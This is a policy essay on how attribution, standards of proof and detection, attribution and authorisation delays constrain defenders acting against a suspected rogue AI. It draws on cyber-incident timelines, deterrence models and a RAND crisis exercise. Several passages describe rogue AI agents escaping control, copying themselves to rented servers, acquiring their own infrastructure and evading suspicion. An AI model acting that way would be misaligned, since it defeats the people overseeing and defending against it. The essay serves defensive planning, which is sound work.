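# Attribution and standards of proof before acting against a suspected rogue AI

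## What attribution is and how much proof different actions need

Attribution means establishing who or what carried out an act and who is accountable for it. Detectives do this when they match a bullet to a gun and the gun to an owner, as do intelligence agencies when they trace a break-in on a government network to a foreign military unit. In most countries, the more forceful legal responses depend on attribution, because a court convicts a particular person and a state retaliates against a particular party. The law also requires stronger evidence for harsher responses. Lawyers call the required strength of evidence the standard of proof.

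A rogue AI is an AI system that acts on its own against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and that no one currently controls. Its developer is the organisation that trained the underlying model. It usually also has an operator, the person or organisation that runs the AI agent (a model with tools that let it act on other computers) and gave it its task. Neither necessarily wanted what the AI then does.

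Lawful defenders are at a disadvantage against a rogue AI. The AI can copy a password, rent a server or move money as soon as it finds a way. A company or police force has to notice the attack, work out what is behind it and often ask a judge for permission, and the AI can carry on in the meantime. In the first post of his 2022 series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that out-of-control AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with roughly the range of human abilities) would have "asymmetric advantages over good AGIs". They can steal resources and lie to people and institutions, and they don't need to coordinate human actors who want different things. Defenders do need that coordination, and rules of proof are one way for people who disagree to settle when force is justified.

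Police have long faced the same asymmetry, because they may need warrants and burglars do not. They still catch some burglars, partly because burglars work at human speed and cannot be in two places at once. Byrnes's worry is strongest if a rogue AI escapes those limits and much of the defence has to wait for proof.

Much defensive work can begin before anyone identifies the attacker. A network administrator who sees a strange machine deleting files can block it without knowing whose it is. Patching a flaw, changing passwords and cutting a connection are also lawful and useful whoever the attacker is. On this opposing view, most defence responds to conduct and doesn't depend on who is responsible, so slow attribution does the defender little harm. Which view is right depends on what a defender has to know before taking a given step.

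### Which machine, which model, which operator, which sponsor

Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) uses an invented case to show how hard it can be to say who is responsible for an intrusion. Someone takes remote control of a US Defense Department computer that Tony runs in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about it. George, who is in Greece, has broken into Karen's computer and is using it to control Tony's. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head, Sergey, is a close friend of an officer in Russia's security service. Two weeks earlier, the officer mentioned over dinner that a facility in San Francisco was giving him trouble.

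Lin's answer is that the question has three meanings: which machine, which human being at the keys, and which party is ultimately to blame.

Finding the machine is mostly forensic work. Investigators find the IP address of Karen's computer in Tony's records, look up which internet provider holds it, and subpoena the provider for the subscriber's name. The provider may have deleted the record, or may share one address among many customers. If investigators do get the name, they search Karen's house with a warrant, find malicious software that contacts an address in Greece, and have to start again under Greek law.

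Identifying the person also requires evidence from outside the computers, because someone else in Greece might have used George's stolen login. An example is a post on a private forum in which George asked about security at the San Francisco site eight days before the attack. Lin thinks that facts alone cannot settle which party is to blame. One could make a plausible case for China, Greece, the crime group or Russia, and the choice among them depends on law and policy.

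Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, had earlier divided the work by level of analysis. Technical analysts ask how the intrusion worked, operational analysts ask what kind of attack and attacker it was, and strategic analysts ask who was responsible and why. Certainty tends to fall from the technical level to the strategic, because a log file can show how an intruder got in but rarely shows a motive. Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree, not a puzzle that is either solved or unsolved, and say its quality depends on the time available, the resources and the adversary's skill. They based this on company reports and interviews with analysts, and the intruders in those cases were people. Investigators could use clues such as working hours and spelling mistakes, which an AI agent may not leave.

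Lin did allow for the perpetrator to be a computer program that someone had left to run on its own. If an AI agent took George's place, investigators would have a further question to answer between identifying the machine and identifying the person, which is what model the agent is and whose copy. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which concerns autonomous weapons and cyber operations by states, separates whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and treats each finding as independent of the others. It cites the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert restatement of how international law applies to cyber operations, for the point that tracing an attack to a government's infrastructure is usually not enough to attribute the attack to that government.

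The operator of a rogue AI may have given it a harmless task, and the attack may have no sponsor. An investigator who has correctly identified the machine and the model could then keep looking for the person who ordered the attack when nobody did. The same network traffic would also fit an operator who wanted the attack, or one who gave careless instructions.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) profiles an AI that has escaped control in the way an analyst would profile a hacking group. It traces the AI's lineage through the laboratory that built it, the training that shaped it and the deployment that gave it room to act, but finds no ideology, associates or communications network. Investigators can follow this lineage early on, but the trail weakens as the AI acquires its own infrastructure. The profile is a projection and isn't based on an observed escape, though the reasoning is sound enough.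 A developer's account records cover an agent that runs through the developer's service, but not a copy on a rented server elsewhere.

Even early on, different parties hold different parts of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the victim sees the harmful actions, the source accounts and the traffic, but that none of these identifies the model's vendor or the customer account behind the agent. When AI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026, the company had contained the attack and was reconstructing it while OpenAI separately investigated odd behaviour in one of its own tests. The attack was attributed only when the two inquiries were connected. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a protocol that would let a victim send traces of an interaction to a vendor, which would match them to a session.

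Which of these questions matters depends on what the defender wants to do. In Lin's account, Tony needs to identify only the machine if he wants to stop the deletions. A prosecutor needs to identify George. A government that hopes to deter the next attack needs to identify the party to blame, since that party could hire another George. Rid and Buchanan write that almost any response, whether by police, diplomats or soldiers, requires identifying the offender first. They disagree with Lin less than they seem to, because the responses they list all target the offender, while Tony is only trying to stop the harm.

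Lin notes, however, that blocking a machine may bring Tony only temporary relief if the adversary has others, and an AI that can copy itself may have many. Tony also has authority only over his own network. He can refuse traffic from Karen's computer, but switching it off would interfere with the property of an innocent woman in another state. The opposing view therefore holds well for shielding a particular victim but less well for removing the AI from the machines it occupies.

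That task requires a list of machines and someone with the power to turn them off, but it does not require proving who is guilty. Identifying the developer or operator is useful here more for practical help than for blame. *Who Owns This Agent?* observes that a vendor that can find the right session can restrict or end the deployment and preserve the evidence.

### How strong the evidence must be

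American courts use a ranked set of standards of proof, and other legal systems have comparable ones. The usual standards are listed below, each with one action it permits.

| Standard | What the evidence has to show | An action it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point to wrongdoing, more than a hunch | Police briefly stop and question someone |
| Probable cause | A fair probability that evidence or criminal property will turn up | A judge issues a warrant to search a house or seize a server |
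| Balance of probabilities ("preponderance of the evidence" in the US) | The claim is more likely true than not | A civil court orders a defendant to pay damages |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | A court commits a person to a psychiatric hospital against their will |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | A criminal court convicts |

Lin's list has a sixth entry, substantial evidence, which American courts use mainly when they review the findings of government agencies.

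How strongly a claim must be proved is separate from what the claim is about. A judge can issue a warrant to search someone's computer even if nobody suspects that person of an attack, because the warrant requires probable cause to expect evidence on the computer. An arrest also requires probable cause, but the evidence has to point to the person arrested. Investigators could therefore seize a server running a suspected rogue AI on fairly modest proof and without naming an attacker, while a lawsuit against the AI's developer would need a named defendant and stronger evidence.

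Lin cites the legal scholar Nicholas Tsagourias, who finds that international law sets no specific standard of evidence for self-defence or the use of force between states. Tsagourias suggests requiring "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest accusations, a threshold he places somewhat below proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that a state that cannot get evidence on another state's territory may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. A company attacked by an AI agent is in a similar position when the decisive records are on the developer's servers. A lawyer could argue that the court's reasoning extends to that situation, but this is not settled law.

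### Confidence levels in intelligence

Governments that treat an attack as a matter of national security mostly rely on intelligence assessments. American intelligence agencies attach one of three confidence levels to a judgement. High confidence generally means the information is of high quality, or the nature of the issue allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or the agencies have serious concerns about their sources. Under the agencies' guidelines, even a high-confidence judgement "is not a fact or a certainty".

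These levels grade the basis for a judgement, not the probability that it is true. In the American estimate of Iran's nuclear programme that Lin quotes, the agencies assessed "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material. Reading "low confidence" as "unlikely" would reverse the meaning. In the same document, they had high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003, but only moderate confidence that the halt still held in mid-2007.

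No rule sets the level of confidence each action requires, as probable cause does for a warrant. Lin describes the working test as whether the decision is reasonable given everything known. Officials tend to want more confidence before a bombing than before a diplomatic protest, and more before they accuse a powerful country than an isolated one. They often have to act on low or moderate confidence because they cannot wait for more evidence. This gives governments more flexibility than courts have, but the suspect has no right to answer the evidence, and nobody excludes information because an agency gathered it improperly.

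### Detection, attribution and authorisation delay

A defender loses time in three stages. Detection delay lasts from the first hostile act until someone notices it. Attribution delay lasts from then until the defender has identified the actor well enough to act. Authorisation delay lasts from then until the defender has legal permission to act.

Suppose an AI agent gets into a freight company's network at 2 a.m. on a Monday with a stolen password. A clerk notices altered invoices at 10 a.m. on Thursday, 80 hours later. The company closes the account within the hour, which cuts off the agent's access, but the agent has already copied itself to a rented server in another country. Investigators need nine days to trace the traffic to that server and to establish, with a developer's help, which model is running on it and that its operator has lost control of it. Getting a court in the other country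 to order a seizure takes six more. The company was exposed for a little over three days, while the agent kept running for more than eighteen. The company could close the account without knowing who was responsible, and doing so ended its own exposure but did not stop the agent. How much the agent's extra running time matters depends on how fast it can grow.

Real cases are less orderly than this. Investigators also need authorisation for smaller steps during attribution. In Lin's scenario, they obtain a subpoena to the internet provider and a warrant for Karen's house before anyone has heard of George. The work is also slower when months pass between an intrusion and the first sign of it, because investigators have far more records to search and routine software updates may have wiped the traces they need.

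Lin writes that attributing an incident may take weeks or months even with skilled analysts, and that it is hard to be both prompt and highly confident. A defender can often get one by giving up some of the other. Lin expects officials to accept more uncertainty when staying silent would hurt them politically, and Rid and Buchanan warn that in a serious crisis officials may have to decide before the analysis is ready. All three were writing about governments that suspected other governments. A government would still be there to hold responsible when the analysis was finished, but a rogue AI might by then be running on different machines.

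## How long governments took to name hackers, from Sony to Viasat

Since Lin made his estimate of weeks or months, governments have publicly named the culprits in several large attacks. The table below gives the number of days from when the victim or a security company found or announced each attack to when the United States formally accused a state. The third column gives an earlier time when someone publicly pointed to the same culprit.

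| Attack | Found or announced | Earlier public sign of the culprit | Formal US accusation | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures: intruders steal data and wipe computers | 24 November 2014 | 18 December 2014: unnamed US officials, in the press | 19 December 2014: North Korea | 25 |
| WannaCry: ransomware spreads by itself to some 150 countries | 12 May 2017 | June 2017: a press report of an intelligence assessment | 18 December 2017: North Korea | 220 |
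| NotPetya: malware destroys data, mostly in Ukraine | 27 June 2017 | 1 July 2017: Ukraine's security service | 15 February 2018: the Russian military | 233 |
| SolarWinds: spies hide code in updates to network software | 13 December 2020 | 5 January 2021: US agencies say "likely Russian" | 15 April 2021: Russia's foreign intelligence service | 123 |
| Microsoft Exchange: intruders exploit flaws in email servers | 2 March 2021 | 2 March 2021: Microsoft names a Chinese state-backed group | 19 July 2021: hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security | 139 |
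| Viasat: an attack disables satellite modems as Russia invades Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | 24 March 2022: unnamed US officials, in the press | 10 May 2022: Russia | 75 |
| Bybit: thieves take about $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange | 21 February 2025 | 21 February 2025: a private investigator | 26 February 2025: North Korea | 5 |

The median is 123 days. In every case someone had pointed to the culprit earlier, in six of the seven within 28 days of discovery. But an early accusation may be a guess that later proves right, so the third column doesn't show when anyone had good evidence.

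The Sony investigation was quick partly because the company called the FBI within hours and partly because the FBI had seen similar tools before. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* (covered in Krebs on Security, 2014) reported that the malware shared lines of code, encryption algorithms and deletion methods with earlier North Korean malware. It also reported that known North Korean IP addresses had communicated with addresses written into the malware, and that the tools resembled those used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in March 2013. An AI agent acting on its own for the first time might leave investigators with no earlier attack to compare it to.

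The FBI withheld some of its evidence to protect its sources. Outside experts doubted the FBI's conclusion until it released more evidence, as Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) recount in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*.

The FBI had a practical reason to hurry in the Bybit case, because the thieves were already moving the money. Its notice listed the addresses holding the stolen funds and asked exchanges to block transactions from them. Exchanges could do that whether or not the thieves were North Korean.

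The table includes only attacks that ended in an accusation. It leaves out attacks that no government could attribute and those whose culprit a government knows but has chosen not to name. The median therefore cannot show how long a typical investigation takes or how often investigations fail.

### NotPetya from the first day to the accusation

NotPetya began on 27 June 2017. The attackers had broken into the company that made M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and sent the malware out through the program's updates. Infected computers showed a ransom demand. The next day, researchers at the security company Kaspersky reported that the identification code shown to victims was random data, so the attackers could not have used it to work out a decryption key. Paying would not have recovered victims' files, and the ransom demand looked like a disguise for an attack meant to destroy data.

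By 4 July another security company, ESET, had described the backdoor in M.E.Doc's software and linked the malware to a group that had attacked Ukrainian targets before. Ukraine's security service had already accused Russia's of the attack on 1 July. Within about a week, analysts had a good account of how the attack worked and of its probable purpose. In Rid and Buchanan's terms, they had made most of their progress at the technical and operational levels. Any government that didn't want to rely on Ukraine, which was at war with Russian-backed forces, still had to determine who had ordered the attack.

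In January 2018 the Washington Post reported that in November the CIA had concluded, with high confidence, that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, was responsible. If the report was right, the CIA took between 127 and 156 days to reach that conclusion, and the White House spoke between 77 and 106 days later.

The British government went first, on 15 February 2018. The UK Foreign Office said in *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* that the attack "masqueraded as a criminal enterprise", and that the National Cyber Security Centre assessed the Russian military as "almost certainly responsible". Researchers had published the first point the previous summer, as Silicon Republic noted in *UK lays the blame for NotPetya cyberattack at Russia's door* (2018). The British judgement about responsibility was new, and the statement gave no technical evidence for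 it. Russia's embassy in London replied that the accusation was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018).

The United States followed within hours, as Axios reported in *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), and the Australian Government also condemned the attack. The White House promised "international consequences" but would not say what they were, according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens 'Consequences' for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). Sanctions came four weeks later.

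By then the damage was long done. The shipping company Maersk alone put its losses at up to $300 million, Fortune (2018) reported. An earlier accusation probably would not have saved Maersk's computers, because the malware disabled them within hours, but it might have made Russia more cautious about the next attack. The same delay of months would matter much more against an attacker that stays active, as a rogue AI might.

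### Why governments wait after they know

Governments take time to name hackers partly out of caution. In June 2017 the Washington Post reported that the US National Security Agency had attributed WannaCry to North Korea with moderate confidence. British officials named North Korea in October, but the White House waited until December. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, said a wrong accusation would have harmed national security more than a quick one would have helped it, according to The Hill. He told reporters at a briefing covered by eWeek that his team "took a lot of time" over classified material. Some of the 220 days between the attack and the White House's accusation therefore probably went into raising that moderate confidence, though nobody outside the government can say how many.

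The rest of the wait comes mostly from protecting sources and coordinating a response, rather than from gathering evidence about the attack. Officials have to decide how much they can reveal without exposing an informant or a tapped network. They also ask allies to join the accusation, which means sharing intelligence with them and agreeing on wording. Britain and the United States coordinated their statements on NotPetya and released them on the same day. Governments may also hold an accusation until sanctions or indictments are ready, or until a diplomatic meeting has passed.

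Governments sometimes save up cases and announce them together. A UK government list of Russian operations includes an attempt to break into the Foreign Office's computers in March 2018, which the UK exposed that October as part of a wider set of accusations against the GRU. The UK took about four months to publicly attribute the disruptive attacks on Georgian websites of 28 October 2019. The list rates each of these attributions "almost certainly", which it defines as a probability of 95% or more. A government that waits for 95% before speaking publicly will often have reached 70% or 80% some time earlier, which is enough for many useful actions.

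Published dates therefore overstate how long it takes to identify an attacker, and they are an even worse guide to when a defender could first have acted. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Microsoft, Facebook and other companies disabled some of the hackers' operations in the week before the White House blamed North Korea for WannaCry. After the Exchange hack, the FBI used a court order to remove the intruders' code from American servers three months before the United States formally accused China.

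Edwards and colleagues use a formal model to explain why a government might know who attacked it and say nothing. In their "blame game", an attacker strikes a victim, and the victim decides whether to blame it. Blame can mean anything from a public accusation to a counterattack. An attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it. The victim gains *g* if it blames a vulnerable attacker. It loses *C* if it blames an invulnerable one, for instance because it has made a threat that it can't carry out. It loses *n* if it stays silent, for instance because the public is angry at the government's inaction.

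Suppose the victim doesn't know which kind of attacker it faces and puts the probability that the attacker is vulnerable at *v*. Blame is then worth *vg* − (1 − *v*)*C* on average, and silence is worth −*n*. The victim should blame the attacker when

*v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

If *g* is 2, *C* is 4 and *n* is 1, the victim needs to think there is more than a one in two chance that blame would hurt the attacker. If public anger raises *n* to 3, the threshold drops to one in six, even though the evidence about the attack is the same. Lin observed the same tendency in officials who fear that staying silent would hurt them politically.

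A victim that knows exactly whom it is dealing with has a simpler choice. It should always blame a vulnerable attacker, and blame an invulnerable one only if staying silent would be worse. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Syria did not at first accuse Israel of destroying a nuclear facility under construction on Syrian territory. Syria probably knew who had done it but had no good way to respond, and accusing Israel without responding would have made it look weak. In 2016, by contrast, public pressure led the Obama administration to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, although Obama doubted that shaming would work.

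In this model, better attribution often does little for the victim, because deterrence depends on whether the attacker loses more from blame than it gains from the attack. If the attacker is invulnerable, the victim cannot deter it, however good the evidence. The model leaves out stopping the attack without blaming anyone, which is the most important option during a continuing intrusion.

Edwards and colleagues also ask when a third party or an accident could start a conflict between two states that would otherwise leave each other alone. A state that is attacked and believes a rival did it may blame the rival, which may then have reason to strike back. A rogue AI running on servers in the rival's territory could start such a conflict without intending to. In that case, a quick public accusation would itself be dangerous.

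### The time before anyone notices

The table also leaves out the time before discovery. The spies behind the SolarWinds hack began sending out tampered updates around March 2020, about nine months before a security company discovered the hack, and the 123 days in the table are counted from that discovery.

The best-known regular measure of detection delay is "dwell time", the number of days an intruder is in a network before someone detects it. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers investigations by Google's incident-response company during 2025, the global median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for cyber espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities.

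The overall median is low partly because many attackers want their victims to notice. In ransomware cases, attackers told the victim about the intrusion 44% of the time. Across all investigations, 52% of victims first found evidence of the intrusion themselves, 34% heard from an outside party and 14% heard from the attacker. A rogue AI that wanted to keep its access would have no reason to announce itself, so the espionage figure is probably the better guide. Even that may be too low, since Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

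Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in is usually gone by the time investigators arrive.

People still dominated the attacks these figures describe. Kutscher (2026) wrote in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. But human criminals had already become much faster at some steps. The median time between one group breaking in and a second group taking over the access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the groups now prepare the handover in advance.

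### When to act on uncertain evidence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models how confident a defender should be before it retaliates, and how attackers adapt to that threshold. Several potential attackers face one defender, which sees an imperfect signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some code, and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

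They count hitting an innocent party as a loss of 1 and the benefit of retaliation as *y*, a number between 0 and 1. If the defender believes with probability β that a suspect is guilty, retaliation is worth *y* − (1 − β) on average, so it should retaliate when β is greater than 1 − *y*. The defender needs to be more than 75% sure if *y* is a quarter, and more than 50% sure if *y* is a half.

This standard of proof weighs the benefits of a response against the harm of a mistake. In an extension, Baliga and colleagues let that harm vary with the weapon. If the harm is *z* instead of 1, the threshold becomes 1 − *y*/*z*, so weaker evidence is enough for a response that would do less harm to an innocent party. Courts follow roughly the same logic when they allow a search on less evidence than a conviction.

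A defender's judgement about who attacked depends on the suspects' reputations as well as the evidence. If the evidence fits two states equally well but one attacks three times as often as the other, the defender should think it 75% likely that the more aggressive state is guilty, leaving false alarms aside. The quieter state can then attack more safely, because suspicion will fall mainly on the other. Baliga and colleagues show that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too. Reputation also explains why attackers imitate states with bad records, as Russian military hackers did when they used North Korean addresses at the 2018 Winter Olympics. A rogue AI could escape suspicion because of North Korea's reputation, even without faking evidence.

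The model separates three kinds of mistake, each with a real case:

- A false alarm is an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which turned out to be a test that the Michigan Democratic Party had commissioned.
- A detection failure is an attack that the victim misses. Iran's engineers blamed faulty parts and incompetence while the Stuxnet worm was damaging their centrifuges.
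- Misidentification is blaming the wrong party. In 1998 the US Defense Department first attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Detecting more attacks can weaken it if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute, because the defender then becomes less sure that any given suspect is responsible.

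The most surprising result is that better evidence can lead to more attacks. In one example, the United States faces a single potential attacker, North Korea, and sees a suspicious signal in three-quarters of attacks and a quarter of the time when there is no attack. Retaliation is worth a half to the United States, so it retaliates only when at least 50% sure. North Korea gains a third from an attack and loses 1 if the United States retaliates. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of suspicious signals.

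Now suppose American analysts learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a quarter of real attacks. They are certain when they find it, but less sure than before when they see the old signal without it, because a real attack might have contained the code. If North Korea still attacked a quarter of the time, the old signal alone would justify only 40% confidence, and the United States would stop retaliating after it. North Korea would then face retaliation only for the quarter of attacks that contain the code, which isn't enough to outweigh its gain of a third. It would attack more often until the old signal again justified retaliation, which happens when it attacks a third of the time.

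The result depends on the attacker knowing how good the defender's evidence is and adjusting to it. Baliga and colleagues note that a defender who could improve its evidence secretly could only gain. A capable AI might well study what investigators look for, but one that knew nothing of their methods would not respond this way.

The defender also does better if it can commit in advance to a rule for retaliation. Under the best rule, it retaliates more aggressively after some signals than it would without the commitment, and may retaliate less aggressively after very ambiguous ones. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), an earlier essay for policymakers by the same three authors, recommends hard retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't.

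Deterrence fails against a rogue AI that doesn't care about retaliation or has no fixed machines to lose, whatever the defender commits to. The threshold of 1 − *y* still applies, because Baliga and colleagues count disrupting an ongoing attack among the benefits of retaliation. In their model, however, the defender decides only once and cannot wait for more evidence.

If a suspected rogue AI is copying itself, waiting for more evidence can weaken the case for acting. Suppose that seizing a server today would remove most of the AI, making *y* equal to 0.4 and the threshold for acting 60%. A defender who is 65% sure that the server holds the AI should seize it. If the AI spreads for a month and the same seizure would then remove only a small part of it, *y* might fall to 0.1 and the threshold would rise to 90%. Even if a month of good investigation raised the defender's confidence to 85%,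 that would be too low to justify the seizure.

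## RAND's crisis exercise and the responses that needed no culprit

Baliga and colleagues worked out how sure a defender should be before it retaliates against a suspect. A government under a large attack has a further difficulty if the best response to one suspect would ruin its chances against another. In 2025 the American research organisation RAND ran a crisis exercise that put 50 people in that position.

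*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same exercise, each with a different group, over two months beginning that spring. The players took the roles of the principals of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run lasted two hours, and the players did no preparation.

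The exercise opens after an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players have to advise the President anyway. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

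### Why the players could not settle on a response

In all four runs, the players debated who was most likely responsible because their advice depended on the answer. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

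The responses conflict most in their extreme versions. The United States could put its forces on alert and still send Beijing a list of servers to disconnect. The players likewise wanted ways to deter states from exploiting the crisis and, in every run, a back channel to China, set up in advance, for dealing with a rogue AI. China would have its own reasons for suspicion, since the attacks were worldwide and many of the leading AI developers are American.

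To choose between these responses, the players mainly needed to know whether China was behind the attack, which is harder than recognising that AI agents carried it out. A state could have released the agents on purpose or lost control of agents it had built for something else. The players asked for ways to trace an agent to its origin or owner and to tell an accident from an intentional attack. In the scenario, they were told that nobody was controlling the agents, which was the most difficult thing to establish.

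One of Lin's two goals of attribution is to separate malicious behaviour from accidents. According to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*, the US transportation secretary blamed an improperly configured router for a nationwide halt to airline traffic. Officials already expecting an AI attack could easily have suspected one.

The players worried about further attacks, and said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive steps. In a real crisis, slow attribution might therefore lead a government to act against the wrong party, as well as delay action against the right one.

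### Measures worth taking whoever was responsible

The players also looked for responses that did not depend on the culprit, which they called "attribution agnostic" or "no-regret" options. They named three:

- hardening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

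These culprit-neutral measures are defences that are lawful and useful whoever the attacker is. They are easier to agree on partly because a mistake does less harm. Suppose that isolating a data centre does ten times as much good if it holds the AI as it does harm if it doesn't. Isolating it is then worthwhile if the chance that the AI is there is more than one in 11, or about 9%. Now suppose that mobilising against China would do ten times as much harm if China were innocent as it would do good if China were guilty. The President would need to be about 91% sure of its guilt. The ratios are invented, but the two thresholds would still be far apart if the ratios were considerably different.

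Calling these responses "no-regret" still understates the harm they can do. Isolating a data centre cuts off every customer who relies on it, possibly including hospitals or banks. The players expected their emergency measures to have large social and economic side effects and asked for better estimates of them.

In all four runs, participants also doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of robots and infrastructure controls. They did not know which systems were most at risk or how to take them offline, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. Companies own most of the equipment, and some of its makers are abroad. The government lacked an inventory of the systems, agreements with their owners, and shutdown switches that would still work after an intruder had taken control. These gaps were a bigger obstacle to a shutdown than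 attribution was.

Some of this work can only happen before an attack. In every run, the players wanted backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care. In one run, they pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a separate, trusted way to talk to each other. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also argues for resilience, because accidents, misuse and contagion between systems can all reduce the benefits of AI.

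Companies received much the same advice before AI agents existed. In the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cichonski, Millar and colleagues told them to concentrate on containing an attack and recovering from it, and warned that identifying even the attacking computer can be "a time-consuming and futile process". The 2012 edition also narrowed the aim of identification from the attacker to the attacking computer. NIST replaced the guide in 2025 with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management*.

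Security experts in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) similarly argued that established security controls can largely contain the threat from AI agents. That is plausible for an organisation that applies the controls well, but less reassuring about a rogue AI, which could move to the computers of people who don't.

Officials can also lose time before they ask who is responsible. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the exercises, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and the players knew roughly what they were facing. They still spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. Measures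 that don't depend on identifying a culprit also need a trigger, which governments can agree on in advance.

### How much weight the exercise can bear

The four RAND groups differed widely in government experience. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them principals, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts and none had been a principal. In the fourth, all 11 were current or former officials. Points that came up in every run, such as the need for quick attribution and the wish for a back channel to China, are therefore more persuasive than those that came up in one or two.

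None of the runs measured outcomes, such as whether isolating a data centre would have slowed the agents or whether China would have answered a call. RAND analysts watched the discussions, then used the notes to identify the judgements on which the players' advice seemed to depend. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs. The results record what informed people said they would want after two hours of light role-play with no real consequences.

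The exercise's script set the one-week attribution. The seven accusations in the earlier table took a median of 123 days, and only the one over Bybit came within a week. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven later games on the same platform, played between June 2025 and April 2026. In their scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to attribute the campaign and decide on a response in a useful time. A mix of protest, propaganda and sabotage may be harder to trace than a single cyberattack, so the comparison is loose, but the later games give no reason to expect attribution within a week.

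Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. Those runs could show how much players' decisions change when attribution is faster. A run in which players never learn who or what was behind the attack would be just as useful.

The exercise is also poor evidence that such an attack is likely. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) criticises AI companies for running similar exercises and traces the method to RAND, which developed it in the 1990s and named it after a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Lawson objects that people start to treat a scenario as evidence of the threat it depicts. In one of RAND's 1996 scenarios, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks. Lawson writes that in the actual war with Iran, cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses. He accepts that planning for an uncertain future is worthwhile,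 and Smith and colleagues claim little more for their exercise than that it helps with such planning.

### What each defence requires

Lin's distinction between stopping an attack and punishing someone for it helps sort the players' options. The table applies it to nine common defences. "Machine" here includes the account or model an attacker acts through.

| What the defender must identify | Defence | Likely effect on a rogue AI |
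|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the attacker | Patching a flaw | Closes one way in |
| Nothing about the attacker | Rotating credentials (replacing passwords and keys) | Makes stolen credentials useless |
| The machine | Blocking its traffic | Keeps that machine out of one network |
| The machine | Suspending an account | Stops agents that depend on the account |
| The machine | Seizing a server | Stops the copies on that server |
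| The machine | Withdrawing a model | Stops agents that depend on the developer's service |
| The operator | Arrest | None directly |
| The responsible state | Sanctions | None directly |
| The responsible state | Force | Depends on whether it destroys the AI's machines |

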